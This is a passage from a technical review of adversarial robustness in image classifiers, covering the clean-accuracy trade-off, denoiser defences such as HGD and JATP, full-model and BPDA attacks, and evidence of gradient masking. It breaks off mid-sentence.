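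The study is too small to establish 90% as the ceiling. All three participants belonged to the research team, and they saw the attacked version of each image before the original, which may have made the originals easier. The human average also includes 7,371 images that nobody labelled, all counted as correct. It also isn't a robust accuracy in the usual sense, because the attack targeted the network, and an attack that targeted people could mislead them more often.

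The match between the two 90% figures may therefore be a coincidence. Even so, the study shows that most of the remaining error, though not all of it, comes from the network, since 1,902 of the 2,629 images were still recognisable.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy but not how well a normally trained network would do. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 networks from RobustBench with two baselines: the best normally trained network for the dataset, and a normally trained network of the same or a similar architecture.

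| Dataset and budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to the best normal network | Gap to a matched architecture | Gap where the match is exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.0 points | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.7 points | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.5 points | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
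| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

The matched comparison is more informative because the best normal networks differ from the robust ones in far more than their training. But for about half of the 186 networks, Bunzel had no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used a related one, such as a WideResNet-40-8 in place of the WideResNet-70-16. These substitutions make little difference on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the gap shrinks by 3.5 points when only exact matches count.

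These averages cover the whole history of the field, including early methods and some unusual ones. The largest gap on CIFAR-10, 54.8 points, belongs to a small network built for provable robustness. The current record network does much better, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%, about two points below the 95% to 96% that Bunzel gives for normally trained WideResNets.

Comparing robust and normal networks of the same architecture may understate how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, because the recent robust networks trained on millions of generated images that the normal ones did not have. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports a cleaner test, in which three sizes of one transformer were trained both normally and adversarially on ImageNet. Normal training gave clean accuracies of 80% to 83%, and adversarial training lowered them by about ten points.

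### Is the trade-off inherent?

Some researchers hold that robustness and clean accuracy inherently conflict, and one can easily construct a problem where they do. Suppose each example has one strong input, equal to +1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time. It also has 400 weak inputs, each of which is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by 0.2 towards the correct label. A classifier that averages the weak inputs is right 99.997% of the time.

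An attacker with a budget of 0.4 can shift every weak input to the wrong side but cannot change the sign of the strong one. A classifier that uses only the strong input therefore has 95% accuracy with or without an attack. To do better on clean examples, a classifier must follow the weak inputs in the 5% of cases where the strong one is misleading. When the strong input is correct, an attack makes the example look exactly like one of those cases. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy must get at least 80% of those cases right, so it gets at least 80% of these attacked examples wrong. Its robust accuracy is at most 19%, however much data it trains on.

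The opposing view is that photographs are not like this. People can still recognise most attacked CIFAR-10 images, so a rule that classifies both clean and attacked images well must exist, and networks fail to find it because they have too little data or the wrong training method. The experiments with extra data support this view. When Gowal and colleagues added images, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7. When Wu and colleagues trained with 50 million generated images, raising the weight that TRADES gives to robustness from 3 to 6 lowered both accuracies by about a point.

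Yet robustness still conflicts with clean accuracy when the data are fixed. When Wang, Li and colleagues strengthened the attack in the last stage of ImageNet training from one step to three, accuracy under PGD rose from 50.6% to 52.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.0%.

Mixing two networks gives a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than changing the training does. On CIFAR-100, a method called MixedNUTS combines a normal network with a robust one and reaches 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.67% for the leading single network. Much of the loss in clean accuracy is evidently avoidable, though avoiding it this way requires running two networks.

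The evidence favours limited data and imperfect training as the main causes on CIFAR-10, where the gap has shrunk to a few points. But some of the conflict is probably inherent at this budget. In early tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks used in training can also produce invalid images. The network then has to learn the label "horse" for a picture that no longer shows a horse, a problem that more data would not fix.

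### Larger budgets and other norms

Adversarial training penalises only the mistakes an attacker can cause within the training budget. Robust accuracy can fall steeply as the budget grows, even for networks trained with the larger budget. On ImageNet, the networks in Bunzel's comparison averaged 46.69% at 4/255, whereas every network Qin and colleagues tested at 16/255 fell below 8%. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' network kept 44% at 8/255, and a smaller network from Mosbach and colleagues kept 6.7% at 16/255. These comparisons involve different networks, so they show only roughly how steeply accuracy falls.

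An attacker may also follow a different rule for what counts as a small change. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ1 distance is the sum of their absolute values. A limit on either distance lets the attacker change a few pixel values a lot if the others stay nearly the same, which an ℓ∞ limit forbids.

Wang, Li and colleagues trained their billion-weight ImageNet network only against ℓ∞ attacks, then tested it under all three rules. The results come from their list of released models.

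| Attack | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.9% |
| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 71.0% |
| ℓ2 | 2 | 70.4% |
| ℓ1 | 75 | 46.7% |

The sizes of the budgets help explain the pattern. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. An ℓ2 attacker who spreads a budget of 2 evenly can change each value by only about 1.3/255, well inside the box that the network trained on. To leave the box, the attacker has to concentrate the change on fewer values. An ℓ1 budget of 75, spread evenly, changes each value even less, but it also lets the attacker switch 75 values from one end of the scale to the other, which is a kind of change that training never included.

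Protection against unfamiliar attacks still improved with scale. The best earlier networks with ℓ∞ training had about 56% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack and 34% under the ℓ1 attack. Architecture matters too. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) replaced the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a short series of convolutions. This made the networks more robust to ℓ∞ attacks and helped even more against attacks not used in training.

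## Does cleaning the input first help an adversarially trained model?

Adding a denoiser to an adversarially trained classifier can make it less robust to white-box attacks. A denoiser is a network that cleans an image before passing it to the classifier. A developer can add one without changing the classifier's weights and can use the same one with several classifiers, but a white-box attacker can attack the two networks together. Under such attacks, three well-known denoisers made an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier much less robust, and a fourth, designed to avoid this problem, made it slightly less robust.

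### Three learned denoisers

All three denoisers learn from pairs of a clean image and its attacked copy. They differ mainly in how they measure the error left after cleaning.

*APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017) trained a denoiser on images attacked with FGSM, using two losses. One is the mean squared difference between the cleaned image and the original. The other penalizes cleaned images that a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish from originals. On CIFAR-10, the denoiser lowered a normally trained classifier's error rate from 77.8% to 26.4% under an FGSM attack with a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error rate on clean images rose only from 9.9% to 10.3%.

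Removing most of the adversarial noise from an image does not guarantee a correct label, as Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) found in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. They first trained an ImageNet denoiser to minimize pixel differences alone. At an attack budget of 16/255, it removed more than 60% of the average pixel change, but accuracy was 13.8%, slightly below the 14.4% without a denoiser. The classifier amplified the remaining noise from layer to layer until it was nearly as disruptive as the original attack.

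Their remedy, the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), measures the error at the classifier's output:

L = ‖ f(P(x̃)) − f(x) ‖₁

Here x is the clean image, x̃ is the attacked copy, P is the denoiser, and f returns the classifier's logits. Training keeps the classifier's weights fixed and needs no labels. With this loss, accuracy on images attacked at 16/255 rose to 69.2%, while clean accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 76.2%. A related version of HGD won a 2017 competition for defences, ahead of 106 other teams.

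In *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020) sought a denoiser that would also protect classifiers it had never trained with. Their neural representation purifier (NRP) trains on images perturbed to change a fixed network's internal features as much as possible, without using labels. Its loss combines feature and pixel differences with a discriminator term. In one test, they computed attacks on an ensemble of other networks and transferred them to a protected classifier. The attacks succeeded on 31.9% of images when NRP was the defense and 82.6% when HGD was.

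### Why oblivious attacks fail

Shen et al. and Liao et al. tested their denoisers with oblivious attacks, which an attacker computes on the classifier without the denoiser. Liao et al. acknowledge in a footnote that their "white-box" attacks are oblivious.

A denoiser has two advantages against an oblivious attack. First, it has already trained on similar perturbations. Liao and colleagues used FGSM and its multi-step version for both training and testing, partly on the same networks. Second, the attacker fits the attack to the exact pixel values they expect the classifier to receive, so even an inaccurate correction may make it fail.

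HGD's corrections are inaccurate. Its cleaned images differed more from the originals in pixel values than the attacked images did. When Liao and colleagues plotted the noise HGD subtracted against the noise the attack had added, the fitted line had a slope above 1, so HGD overcorrected. They concluded that HGD works partly by adding its own perturbation that favours the right label. Such a correction helps only if the attacker doesn't take it into account.

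Athalye and Carlini (2018) argue in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* that resistance to oblivious attacks has no practical value, because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Carlini had helped define the oblivious threat model a year earlier, but only to show that some defences fail even against an extremely weak attacker.

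Oblivious tests still appear in recent work. *DRIFT* (2025), which filters the image before classification, first reports results against an attacker who has the classifier's weights but doesn't know about the filter. One network kept 74.30% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. AutoAttack is a demanding test, but here it was run on the classifier alone, while the final predictions came from the filter and classifier together.

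### Attacking the full model

Write T for the classifier and P for the denoiser. The full model is T(P(x)), a single network in which the first layers happen to output an image. By the chain rule, the gradient of its loss is

∇ₓ L( T(P(x)), y ) = J(x)ᵀ g

The vector g is the gradient of the classifier's loss at the cleaned image P(x). J(x) is a table of derivatives showing how much each pixel value of the cleaned image changes with each pixel value of the input. An oblivious attacker leaves out J(x) and computes g at the uncleaned input x. A full-model attacker includes J(x) and computes g at P(x), which standard software does automatically because a denoiser is a differentiable network.

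The attack needs no changes. Athalye and Carlini ran ordinary PGD on HGD and its classifier together, and accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0% at a budget of 4/255. Targeted attacks produced the chosen label every time. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, had already broken APE-GAN the same way, using an attack that searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that produces a chosen wrong label. It succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image they tried. The denoiser gave the otherwise undefended classifier a little protection, raising the average change needed from 0.43 to 0.72.

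Naseer and colleagues tested NRP against an attacker who knows its training data and method but not its weights. The attacker trains a similar denoiser, attacks through it, and transfers the resulting images to the real defense. The attack uses backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces a layer's gradient with that of a simpler function. On one adversarially trained classifier, it succeeded at most 18.8% of the time, compared with 47.7% for an ordinary transfer attack without NRP. This is a harder test than an oblivious attack, but it is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who has the real weights.

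### The robustness degradation effect

In these full-model attacks, the classifiers used with HGD and APE-GAN were trained normally, so they had almost no robustness to lose. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) instead put denoisers in front of adversarially trained classifiers. Their main classifier was an 18-layer network trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Without a denoiser, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.10%.

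They trained three denoisers for this classifier: APE-G (the APE-GAN denoiser), HGD, and a smaller version of NRP. For the first two, they replaced the original training attacks with 40-step PGD on the classifier. They then attacked each denoiser and the classifier together, with full access to the weights of both.

| Denoiser | Clean accuracy | PGD, 40 steps | PGD with DLR loss, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
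|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-G | 78.40% | 34.94% | 33.11% | 16.35% |
| HGD | 78.17% | 13.84% | 12.66% | 17.36% |
| NRP | 78.38% | 24.28% | 22.94% | 18.51% |

Each denoiser lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 26 to 28 points, which Zhou and colleagues call the robustness degradation effect. This effect cannot be detected from clean accuracy. On another classifier, which they trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues, clean accuracy was 82.38% without a denoiser and between 82.43% and 82.64% with one.

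AutoAttack did worse against HGD than both PGD attacks. This is unexpected, because AutoAttack includes two 100-step gradient attacks and should normally do at least as well as one 40-step PGD run. The paper does not explain the result. AutoAttack may have had trouble with this loss surface, or the researchers may have run the tests differently. Either way, the lowest upper bound on HGD's robust accuracy is 12.66%, not 17.36%, and it could fall further if an image counted as correct only when the model classified it correctly under every attack.

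APE-G shows the opposite pattern. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to less than half of what remains under either PGD attack. This large gap suggests that gradients through APE-G are a poor guide for ordinary PGD. Testing only with 40-step PGD would underestimate the loss of robustness, putting it at about ten points.

Zhou and colleagues also report a few lower accuracies, such as 11.78% for NRP, under an attack they call FWA. That attack limits the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness moves between pixels and how far. Its images can fall outside the ℓ∞ box, so these accuracies should not be ranked with the others.

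The effect does not depend on the exact figure for HGD, since all three denoisers lost far more accuracy than any plausible error in the tests would explain. It is less certain how general the effect is, because the 44.10% classifier is small and much less robust than the leading CIFAR-10 networks, and Zhou and colleagues did not test the denoisers on a network as robust as those.

### How a denoiser can enlarge an attack

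A denoiser can remove oblivious attacks perfectly and still make the full model easier to attack. The earlier three-input model has a score of 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ and a budget of 0.1. Suppose that x₂ and x₃ are always equal in clean examples, so the difference d = x₂ − x₃ is zero. An oblivious attacker lowers x₁ and x₃ by 0.1 and raises x₂ by 0.1, which makes d = 0.2. A denoiser can undo this attack by adding d/2 to x₁ and x₃ and subtracting d/2 from x₂, and it leaves clean examples unchanged.

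With this denoiser in front, the full model's score is 2x₁ + 0.75x₂ − 1.25x₃. An attacker can now lower the score by 0.1 × (2 + 0.75 + 1.25) = 0.40, compared with 0.35 before, by lowering x₁ and x₂ and raising x₃. This makes the gap −0.2, so the denoiser returns x₂ and x₃ to their original values but lowers x₁ by another 0.1. The classifier then receives an x₁ that has moved by 0.2, twice the budget. An example with a score of 0.38 was safe without the denoiser but is not safe with it.

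Zhou and colleagues found a similar enlargement in images. When they attacked a full model with PGD, the average ℓ1 distance from the clean images rose from 7.51 before the denoiser to 18.68 after it, about 2.5 times. They do not give the units, but 7.51 would fit an average change per pixel value on the scale from 0 to 255, where the budget is 8. If so, the denoiser's output differed from the clean image by an average of more than twice the largest change the classifier had trained on. Carlini and Wagner had found a smaller effect with APE-GAN, which increased the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8.

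If a denoiser enlarges the attacker's changes, this matters more for an adversarially trained classifier than for an undefended one, because the trained classifier's robustness falls quickly beyond its training budget. If the denoiser enlarged every change by a factor of 2.5, a budget of 8/255 would become 20/255 at the classifier's input. The attacker could produce only the images within that larger budget that the denoiser can output, so accuracy might not fall as far as it would under a direct attack with a budget of 20/255.

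The measured distances do not prove that enlarging the noise is enough to cause the drop. Part of the 18.68 may be harmless error that the denoiser would make even on a clean image, which Zhou and colleagues do not report separately. HGD also increased the pixel noise under oblivious attacks, yet it restored most of the accuracy. In a full-model attack, unlike an oblivious one, the attacker can steer the denoiser's error toward a wrong label.

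### Joint adversarial training

Zhou and colleagues first tried retraining APE-G and HGD with their original losses, but on attacks against the full model. Unlike attacks on the classifier alone, these adapt to the denoiser's current weights. Both denoisers became more robust, but the classifier was still more robust without them.

They then designed a new defence, joint adversarial training based pre-processing (JATP). Despite the name, its standard version updates only the denoiser and keeps the classifier fixed. Each training step starts with an attack on the full model's features. For each clean image x, the program searches the ε-ball for the image x̃ that changes the features at an inner layer the most:

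x̃ = arg max over x′ in the ball of d( h(P(x′)), h(P(x)) )

The function h returns the classifier's features at that layer, and d measures the distance between two sets of features. Zhou and colleagues use no labels in the search because a defence trained on an attack that follows the label loss can learn patterns specific to that attack, which may not help against others.

Next, the program passes x̃ through the denoiser and the classifier and computes a loss with four terms:

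L = −log pᵧ(P(x̃)) − log( 1 − max pₖ(P(x̃)) ) + 5 · d( h(P(x̃)), h(P(x)) ) · ( 1 − pᵧ(P(x)) ) + 3 · ‖ P(x̃) − x ‖₂

Here pᵧ is the classifier's probability for the true label, and the maximum is over the wrong labels. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the attacked image after cleaning. The second term is large when a single wrong label has a high probability. If the true label has a probability of 0.6 and one wrong label has 0.3, the second term is 0.36. If nine wrong labels instead share the remaining 0.4 equally, it is about 0.05.

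The third term keeps the features of the attacked image close to those of the clean one after both pass through the denoiser. Its weight, 1 − pᵧ(P(x)), is largest for clean images that the full model gets wrong. The first three terms make up the adversarial loss. The last term, the pixel loss, keeps the cleaned image close to the original.

Finally, the program updates the denoiser's weights to lower the total loss, and the next attack targets the updated denoiser. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the pixel loss mainly made the denoiser less useful with other classifiers, while removing either the first two terms or the feature term made it much less robust.

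On the TRADES classifier, JATP reached 43.25% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with at most 18.51% for the other denoisers. It reached 43.54% under PGD with the DLR loss, so there is no sign of the large gap between attacks that APE-G showed. But the classifier alone had 44.10%. JATP avoided nearly all the loss of robustness that the other denoisers caused, though the classifier was still slightly more robust without any denoiser.

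### Moving the denoiser to other classifiers

Zhou and colleagues also placed the same denoisers in front of three other classifiers, one trained with the PGD method of Mądry and colleagues and the others with two later variants, MMA and MART. In a further version, JATP′, they updated a classifier together with the denoiser during training, then used only the denoiser with these three classifiers.

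| Classifier | Attack | No denoiser | APE-G | HGD | NRP | JATP | JATP′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | PGD | 43.29% | 27.35% | 7.86% | 13.71% | 41.65% | 43.89% |
| PGD training | DLR | 43.27% | 30.68% | 10.23% | 17.72% | 42.75% | 42.99% |
| MMA | PGD | 43.56% | 29.02% | 9.09% | 16.56% | 41.73% | 42.82% |
| MMA | DLR | 42.60% | 30.59% | 10.29% | 18.46% | 40.89% | 41.64% |
| MART | PGD | 48.54% | 34.34% | 10.97% | 21.32% | 46.75% | 48.29% |
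| MART | DLR | 44.90% | 32.15% | 11.31% | 20.26% | 43.29% | 45.00% |

The three older denoisers lowered robustness in every row. JATP also lowered it in every row, by 0.5 to 1.8 points, but raised clean accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points, which a developer could see as a reasonable trade.

JATP′ did better than no denoiser in two of the six comparisons, by 0.6 and 0.1 points, and worse in the other four, by up to one point. The comparisons leave out AutoAttack, which could easily reverse differences this small. The three classifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested also don't include the one trained with JATP′, so these results don't show how robust the jointly trained pair is.

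### Why joint training should do no harm

In principle, a jointly trained front end should be at least as good as none, because it can learn the identity map, which returns each image unchanged. Let R(P, T) be the average worst-case loss of classifier T behind front end P on the training images. If the identity is among the functions that the front end can represent, then

min over P of R(P, T) ≤ R(identity, T)

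The right-hand side is the loss of the classifier alone. The same inequality holds if training also adjusts the classifier. So a drop in robustness means the training minimised something other than R, failed to find a good minimum, or found one that did not generalise to new images.

Denoisers trained on oblivious attacks minimise a different loss from R. In the three-input example, the oblivious loss is lowest for a front end that makes the true worst case worse. JATP's objective is closer to R, but it includes a pixel loss that penalises returning an attacked image unchanged. That loss would equal the size of the attack, so training would push the front end to alter the image even where doing so made the prediction less robust.

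The architecture also makes it harder for JATP to learn to return an image unchanged. HGD adds its estimate of the negative noise to the input, so an estimate of zero leaves the image as it was. Naseer and colleagues deliberately gave NRP no such shortcut from input to output because it could carry adversarial noise through. JATP uses NRP's architecture, so it has to learn to reproduce every image through its convolutional layers. A version of JATP with a shortcut and no pixel loss would be a fairer test of whether a front end can help, but Zhou and colleagues do not report one.

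If a jointly trained front end did raise robustness, the gain could come from the added layers rather than from cleaning, because larger adversarially trained networks tend to be more robust. A fair test would compare the full model with a single network of the same total size, trained the same way.

### Other front ends that take part in training

Training a front end against full-model attacks predates JATP. *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders* (2019) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, while PGD attacked the autoencoder and classifier together, whereas HGD learned from a fixed set of attacked images. The paper reported that this defense withstood adaptive white-box PGD. This is evidence that a front end can provide robustness, but not that it makes an adversarially trained classifier more robust.

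More recently, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting* (2025) reported gains on adversarially trained classifiers. Its method modifies the image with learned prompts before passing it to a classifier with fixed weights. Under AutoAttack, this raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 37 points for a normally trained classifier, and adversarially trained ones improved as well. But the paper reports adaptive attacks in a separate comparison, so its AutoAttack figures probably come from attacks on the classifier alone. If so, they are no better evidence than HGD's original results.

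Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, reverse JATP's approach by keeping the front end fixed and training the classifier to work with it. The front end adds random noise and then repeatedly applies a bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, the filter alone raised accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack only from 0.2% to 1.0%.

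An adversarially trained 28-layer network scored 58.28% under AutoAttack without the front end and 67.24% with it. Clean accuracy fell by about one point. A version of AutoAttack that accounts for the noise by averaging gradients over random draws lowered the front-end score to 62.36%, removing more than half of the apparent gain. The remaining four-point gain is a better result than JATP achieved, but it comes from Stalder and colleagues' own tests. The network used 50 filter passes at test time, compared with 10 in training, and backpropagating through all 50 may give the attacker poor gradients.

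## How can a preprocessing layer raise the score without raising robustness?

A preprocessing layer can raise measured robust accuracy by making the test's attack fail. Some layers barely change the image but make the full model's gradient useless for finding adversarial examples. Those examples still exist, and an attacker who works around the layer can find them.

### Replacing a layer's gradient

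Suppose a layer rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 17, which reduces the 256 possible values to 16. Every value from 94 to 110 becomes 102, so a small change to a value of 100 doesn't change the layer's output. The layer's slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps between levels, where it is undefined. By the chain rule, the gradient of the full model's loss with respect to the input is also zero, so PGD never moves from its starting point.

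The rounding gives little protection. With a budget of 8 levels, an attacker can lower the value from 100 to 92, which the layer rounds to 85 instead of 102. The classifier then receives a change of 17 levels, about twice the budget. Raising the value to 108 has no effect, because the layer still rounds it to 102.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner proposed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for such layers. The attacker runs the real layer P when computing the prediction, but replaces its derivative with that of a simpler function. If P returns an image close to its input, the simplest replacement is the identity, which has a slope of 1:

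∇ₓ L( T(P(x)), y ) ≈ ∇_z L( T(z), y ), evaluated at z = P(x)

With the rounding layer, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded image and applies the step to the unrounded one. Each step is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. When a layer has no obvious simple replacement, the attacker can use any differentiable function that approximates it.

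The attack has to keep the real layer in the forward pass. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times weaker against one defence and failed completely against another.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" used BPDA to attack several image transformations that Guo and colleagues had proposed as ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and reducing the number of pixel levels. The strongest of these defences had kept more than 60% accuracy in the original tests, but fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget that Guo and colleagues had considered. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby, fell from a claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%. Placing it in front of an adversarially trained classifier added no robustness. Of nine defences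 from one 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness, seven relied on unusable gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

BPDA with the identity can also be weaker than an attack with the true gradient. In the earlier three-input example, the denoiser undoes any change that raises x₂ and lowers x₃ by the same amount. BPDA with the identity makes such a change and also lowers x₁, which the denoiser reverses too, so the score stays the same. An attack with the true gradient lowers the score by 0.40. An evaluator should therefore try both attacks.

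### Thermometer encoding

Buckman and colleagues (2018) combined a layer of this kind with adversarial training in *Thermometer Encoding*. They accepted the explanation that networks are vulnerable because they respond almost linearly to their inputs, and tried to break this linearity at the input. Their layer replaces each pixel value with a row of bits that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Similar values get similar codes, but the code changes in jumps, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

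Adversarial training needs an attack, so "Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" introduced one for thermometer-encoded images. Logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA) gives each pixel value a set of probabilities over the levels within the budget, adjusts them by following the gradient, and then picks the most probable level. With 16 levels and seven attack steps in both training and testing, the CIFAR-10 network was 79.16% accurate under attack at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The best earlier result was 50.0%, from Mądry and colleagues.

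The 2017 workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* already contained evidence against this figure. It also reports a transfer attack, which uses images computed on an ordinary adversarially trained network:

| Levels | Accuracy under LS-PGA | Accuracy under transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.88% | 72.96% |
| 8 | 67.23% | 71.11% |
| 16 | 79.16% | 67.96% |
| 32 | 72.91% | 59.32% |
| 64 | 69.37% | 51.82% |

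With four or eight levels, the white-box attack was stronger than the black-box attack, as expected. With 16 or more, the black-box attack was stronger, even though the attacker had no access to the network. With 64 levels, accuracy was 69.37% under the white-box attack but 51.82% under the black-box attack, so robust accuracy was at most 51.82%.

The gap was even larger on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, where accuracy was 94.77% under LS-PGA and 48.67% under the transfer attack. But an ordinary adversarially trained network in the same test also did worse under transfer (46.77%) than under a white-box attack (59.63%). So the encoding does not explain the whole gap, and the ten-step white-box attacks were probably too weak.

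Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked the encoding with BPDA. Bit k of an l-level code is 1 when the pixel value x is above k/l. For the backward pass, they replaced this jump with a ramp:

qₖ(x) = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

The ramp is zero up to k/l and then rises with a slope of 1, which gives the attack a gradient to follow. The attack reduced a network with the encoding but no adversarial training to 0% accuracy, whereas LS-PGA had left 50%. The network with both fell from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47% in these tests, so adding the encoding made the network about 17 points less robust.

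They attribute the loss to the attack used in training. The network learned to resist LS-PGA, which is comparatively weak, but nothing in its training made it robust to stronger attacks. A layer that hides the gradient can therefore make adversarial training less effective, as well as making the test less reliable.

### A front end with ordinary gradients

Rounding and thermometer codes are easy to suspect because they have no useful derivative, but Boytsov and colleagues found the same problem with a fully differentiable front end. The figures here come from the first version of their paper (February 2024), which they revised in August 2025.

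They placed DnCNN, a standard convolutional denoiser, in front of a classifier with fixed weights. Like HGD, DnCNN has a skip connection, a shortcut from input to output. Such shortcuts usually help gradients pass through a network.

Boytsov and colleagues used ordinary adversarial training on the full model. They ran PGD against the denoiser and classifier together, but updated only the denoiser to lower the cross-entropy loss. Their front end has a skip connection, which JATP's lacked, and their training leaves out JATP's pixel loss. They used a tiny learning rate, around 10⁻⁶, and stopped after one epoch or less, whereas adversarial training on CIFAR-10 normally takes dozens of epochs.

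The table covers classifiers that had only normal training. The perturbation budgets are 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet. PGD ran for 50 steps with five restarts. The next column combines AutoAttack's gradient attacks, and Square Attack uses only the classifier's output scores.

| Classifier behind the front end | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack, gradient attacks | Square | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
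| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 97% | 96% | 85% | 1% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 68% | 65% | 48% | 2% | 0% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 84% | 80% | 59% | 3% | 1% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 70% | 68% | 28% | 2% | 0% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 82% | 79% | 48% | 21% | 0% |

Without the front end, PGD reduced all six classifiers to 1% accuracy or less. Boytsov and colleagues tested 500 images for each CIFAR network and 200 for each ImageNet network, so the larger percentages are uncertain by up to nine points, which is far too little to affect the comparison. The recipe also worked on every other network they tried.

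The complete AutoAttack suite would have shown that most of these networks weren't robust, because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. A developer who ran only gradient attacks, even with many steps and two or three loss functions, would have reported them as robust.

The successful BPDA attack was simple. Because the front end changes images so little, Boytsov and colleagues computed the classifier's gradient at the original input, as if there were no front end. They ran only ten steps with five restarts.

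### Adversarially trained classifiers behind the same front end

Boytsov and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with classifiers adversarially trained at three budgets, and attacked them all at 8/255. In this test, they bypassed the front end with a transfer attack, running AutoAttack's version of PGD on the classifier alone and passing the resulting images to the full model. They also tested random ensembles, which pick one of three such models at random each time they process an image.

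| Training budget | Model | Clean | Gradient attacks | Gradient attacks and Square | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Single | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| 2/255 | Random ensemble | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | Single | 92.2% | 90.6% | 56.4% | 32.6% |
| 4/255 | Random ensemble | 92.2% | 90.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | Single | 84.8% | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% |
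| 8/255 | Random ensemble | 84.8% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

The single model trained at 2/255 correctly classified 476 of the 500 sampled images before any attack. All the gradient attacks together made it misclassify 14 of those. Square Attack made it misclassify another 257, and the transfer attack left only 76 correct.

Adversarial training at 8/255 made the full model more robust and the test somewhat less misleading. The gap between the gradient attacks and the transfer attack shrank from 77 points to 39. But the complete AutoAttack suite still overstated the single model's accuracy by 17 points. Square Attack alone was enough to expose the masking with a normally trained classifier, but not with an adversarially trained one.

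This transfer attack is the oblivious attack from the previous section, and it was by far the strongest attack in the table. Failing against it proves that a defense is weak, although resisting it proves little.

These results show that the reported gain was false. At 8/255, the single model's reported 82.6% would have beaten the CIFAR-10 leaderboard record by nearly nine points, but its actual robust accuracy was at most 43.6%. The comparison leaves out the same classifiers without the front end, so it does not show whether the front end made them more or less robust.

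### The evidence for masking

Boytsov and colleagues give three reasons for attributing these results to gradient masking. One is that, as they increased the attack budget, accuracy quickly fell to zero for ordinary adversarially trained networks but declined much more slowly with the front end. With the front end, it stayed above zero even at a budget of 1, which lets the attacker replace the whole image. This means the attack failed, as it did on the ballot classifiers of Mahmood and colleagues.

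Attacks that don't use gradients also did better against the front end than attacks that do. Besides Square Attack, Boytsov and colleagues tried a zero-order version of PGD, which estimates gradients by raising and lowering pixel values, in groups to save computation, and comparing the losses. It left the normally trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with the front end at 5% accuracy, compared with 88% for standard PGD. On adversarially trained networks without a front end, standard PGD was the stronger attack. For example, an 18-layer network kept 42% accuracy under standard PGD and 53% under the zero-order version.

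The most direct evidence is that bypassing the front end works, although the only thing that changes is how the attacker computes the gradient.

### How a layer close to the identity can mislead an attack

A function can stay very close to its input and still have a completely different slope. The following example is an illustration, not an explanation that Boytsov and colleagues give for their front end. Suppose a layer applies this function to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1:

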